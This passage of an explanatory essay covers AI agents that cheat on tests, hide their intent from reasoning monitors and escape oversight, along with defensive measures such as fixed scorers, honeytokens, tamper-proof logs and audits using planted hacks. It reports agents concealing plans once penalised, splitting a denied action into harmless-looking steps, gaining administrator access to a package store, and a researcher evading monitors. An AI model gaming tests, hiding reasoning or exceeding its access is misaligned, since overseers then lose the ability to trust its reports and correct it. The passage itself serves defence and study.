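This calculation considers only incentives. It assumes that training finds the behavior with the highest reward, that the agent loses no reward by staying silent, and that the monitor never flags honest work. A real model may need to write down its plan to carry out a complicated hack, in which case staying silent would reduce its reward. But an experiment by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had a similar outcome. When they penalized reasoning that their monitor flagged, the models hid their intent and most of the cheating continued. A developer who watched only the monitor's flags could have mistaken this for a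 large improvement.

METR proposes fixing the scoring program instead. If the hardcoded dates in this example no longer pass, the open and silent hacks both earn no reward, so neither has an advantage over the other. An honest attempt then earns more reward on average than either hack on any problem the agent can sometimes solve, at least until the agent finds another hack.

Sometimes the instructions need fixing too. IT Brief UK describes an agent at OpenAI that met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it, including splitting a suspicious action into steps that looked harmless individually. OpenAI found that its prompt had encouraged this and reworded the prompt. Similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

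Rogero also describes inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that then hacks is following its instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying. The model also has less reason to hide the hack, so developers learn where their tests are weak. Researchers don't fully understand why this works, and it has known gaps, so its proponents recommend combining it with other protections.

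Developers could also try to deter cheating by making agents think they might get caught. Honeytokens are false information that defenders plant in a database so that any use of it reveals an intruder. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) discusses the economist Joshua Gans's argument that agents may become more cautious merely because honeytokens might exist. In the date-parser benchmark, the equivalent would be a fake later commit with a correct fix and an unusual variable name. An agent that copied the fix would reveal the lookup in its finished code, even if nobody had kept the transcript.

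The paper models a honeytoken as an increase in the risk of detection that agents perceive. But the model assumes that agents know this risk exactly, whereas Gans is interested in agents that don't know whether a trap exists. His argument is informal, and the model is theoretical. Neither shows whether a more cautious agent would do honest work or just check each commit for traps before copying it.

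### How well current agents hide cheating

So far, agents seem to conceal much less than these incentives might suggest. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an October post for METR, Rein (2026) judges that current systems are still "relatively bad at concealing their misbehavior from human reviewers". The recent incidents left a lot of evidence in written reasoning, logs and other records. In one case he links to, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes after it reached an outside chatbot, and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later.

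Rein's evidence comes from incidents that somebody discovered, so it may leave out agents that hid their tracks well. Direct tests of the ability to conceal are therefore useful. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports on an OpenAI-led study that asked 13 models to change their written reasoning while solving problems, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models succeeded in between 0.1% and about 15% of cases. This supports Rein's judgment, although the models were older ones, such as o3 and GPT-5.2. They were also following instructions, whereas the models in Baker's experiment learned to leave out a plan through thousands of penalties.

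METR had similarly concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 couldn't have hidden a large unauthorized operation from "an active investigation by the company" (quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, 2026). The events at OpenAI show how much depends on what investigators do with their findings. A team came across some of the agents' messages in May, and responders traced an alert to the messages in June, but the agents kept using the store until it crashed.

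Agents may also be getting better at concealment. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), AISI warns that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in its tests of unreleased models. This doesn't contradict Rein, because agents can be getting better at something they still do badly, but it makes his judgment a poor basis for deciding how to monitor the next generation of models.

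A fall in visible cheating could mean that models cheat less or that they hide it better. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on its software tasks. METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was open, because more serious problems would probably have been visible too. But if future models showed far less bad behavior, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Developers could also check held-out tests, whose results don't depend on the agent's openness. If monitors flagged fewer runs but programs still failed as many of these tests, developers would have reason to doubt that the cheating had stopped.

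### What makes a record reliable

An agent that can change a record can make it useless to a reviewer. For example, after agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store in June, investigators couldn't safely rely on that server's records without comparing them with others. A safer system copies a record of each action to a separate machine as it happens, where the agent can't alter it. A colleague's earlier copy of the Git history protects Priya's company in the same way.

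Rein recommends treating the programs that record and display an agent's activity as critical to security. He includes the display because a reviewer may see the record only through it. He also recommends treating everything the agent writes as untrusted. Moving a transcript to a safer machine doesn't make the agent's explanation true. In the Hugging Face investigation, the analysis models that accepted the agent's claims too readily were reading records that OpenAI held.

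A record must also include the incriminating part. A METR researcher who played a misbehaving agent at Anthropic got past the company's monitors with modest effort, but METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost immediately. A real agent might write fewer notes, as some models did in AISI's tests, so the record also needs to include every command and its result. A company could check for missing runs by comparing the number of transcripts with the number of sessions on its bill from the model's developer.

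Finally, someone has to read the record and be able to act on it. In the chatbot case, the monitor worked quickly, but the run continued for two and a half hours after the review began. In the June case, the responders left the run going. A company can decide in advance which findings require stopping a run immediately, so that an engineer on call doesn't have to decide alone whether an odd message board matters.

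The company can also test its reviewers. Suppose it secretly adds 20 transcripts with known hacks to a month's records, and the people responsible for stopping runs learn of six. Its process of reading, recognizing and reporting hacks has then caught 30% of the planted cases. With only 20 cases, the true rate could easily be 15% or 50%, and it could be lower still for hacks that nobody thought to plant.
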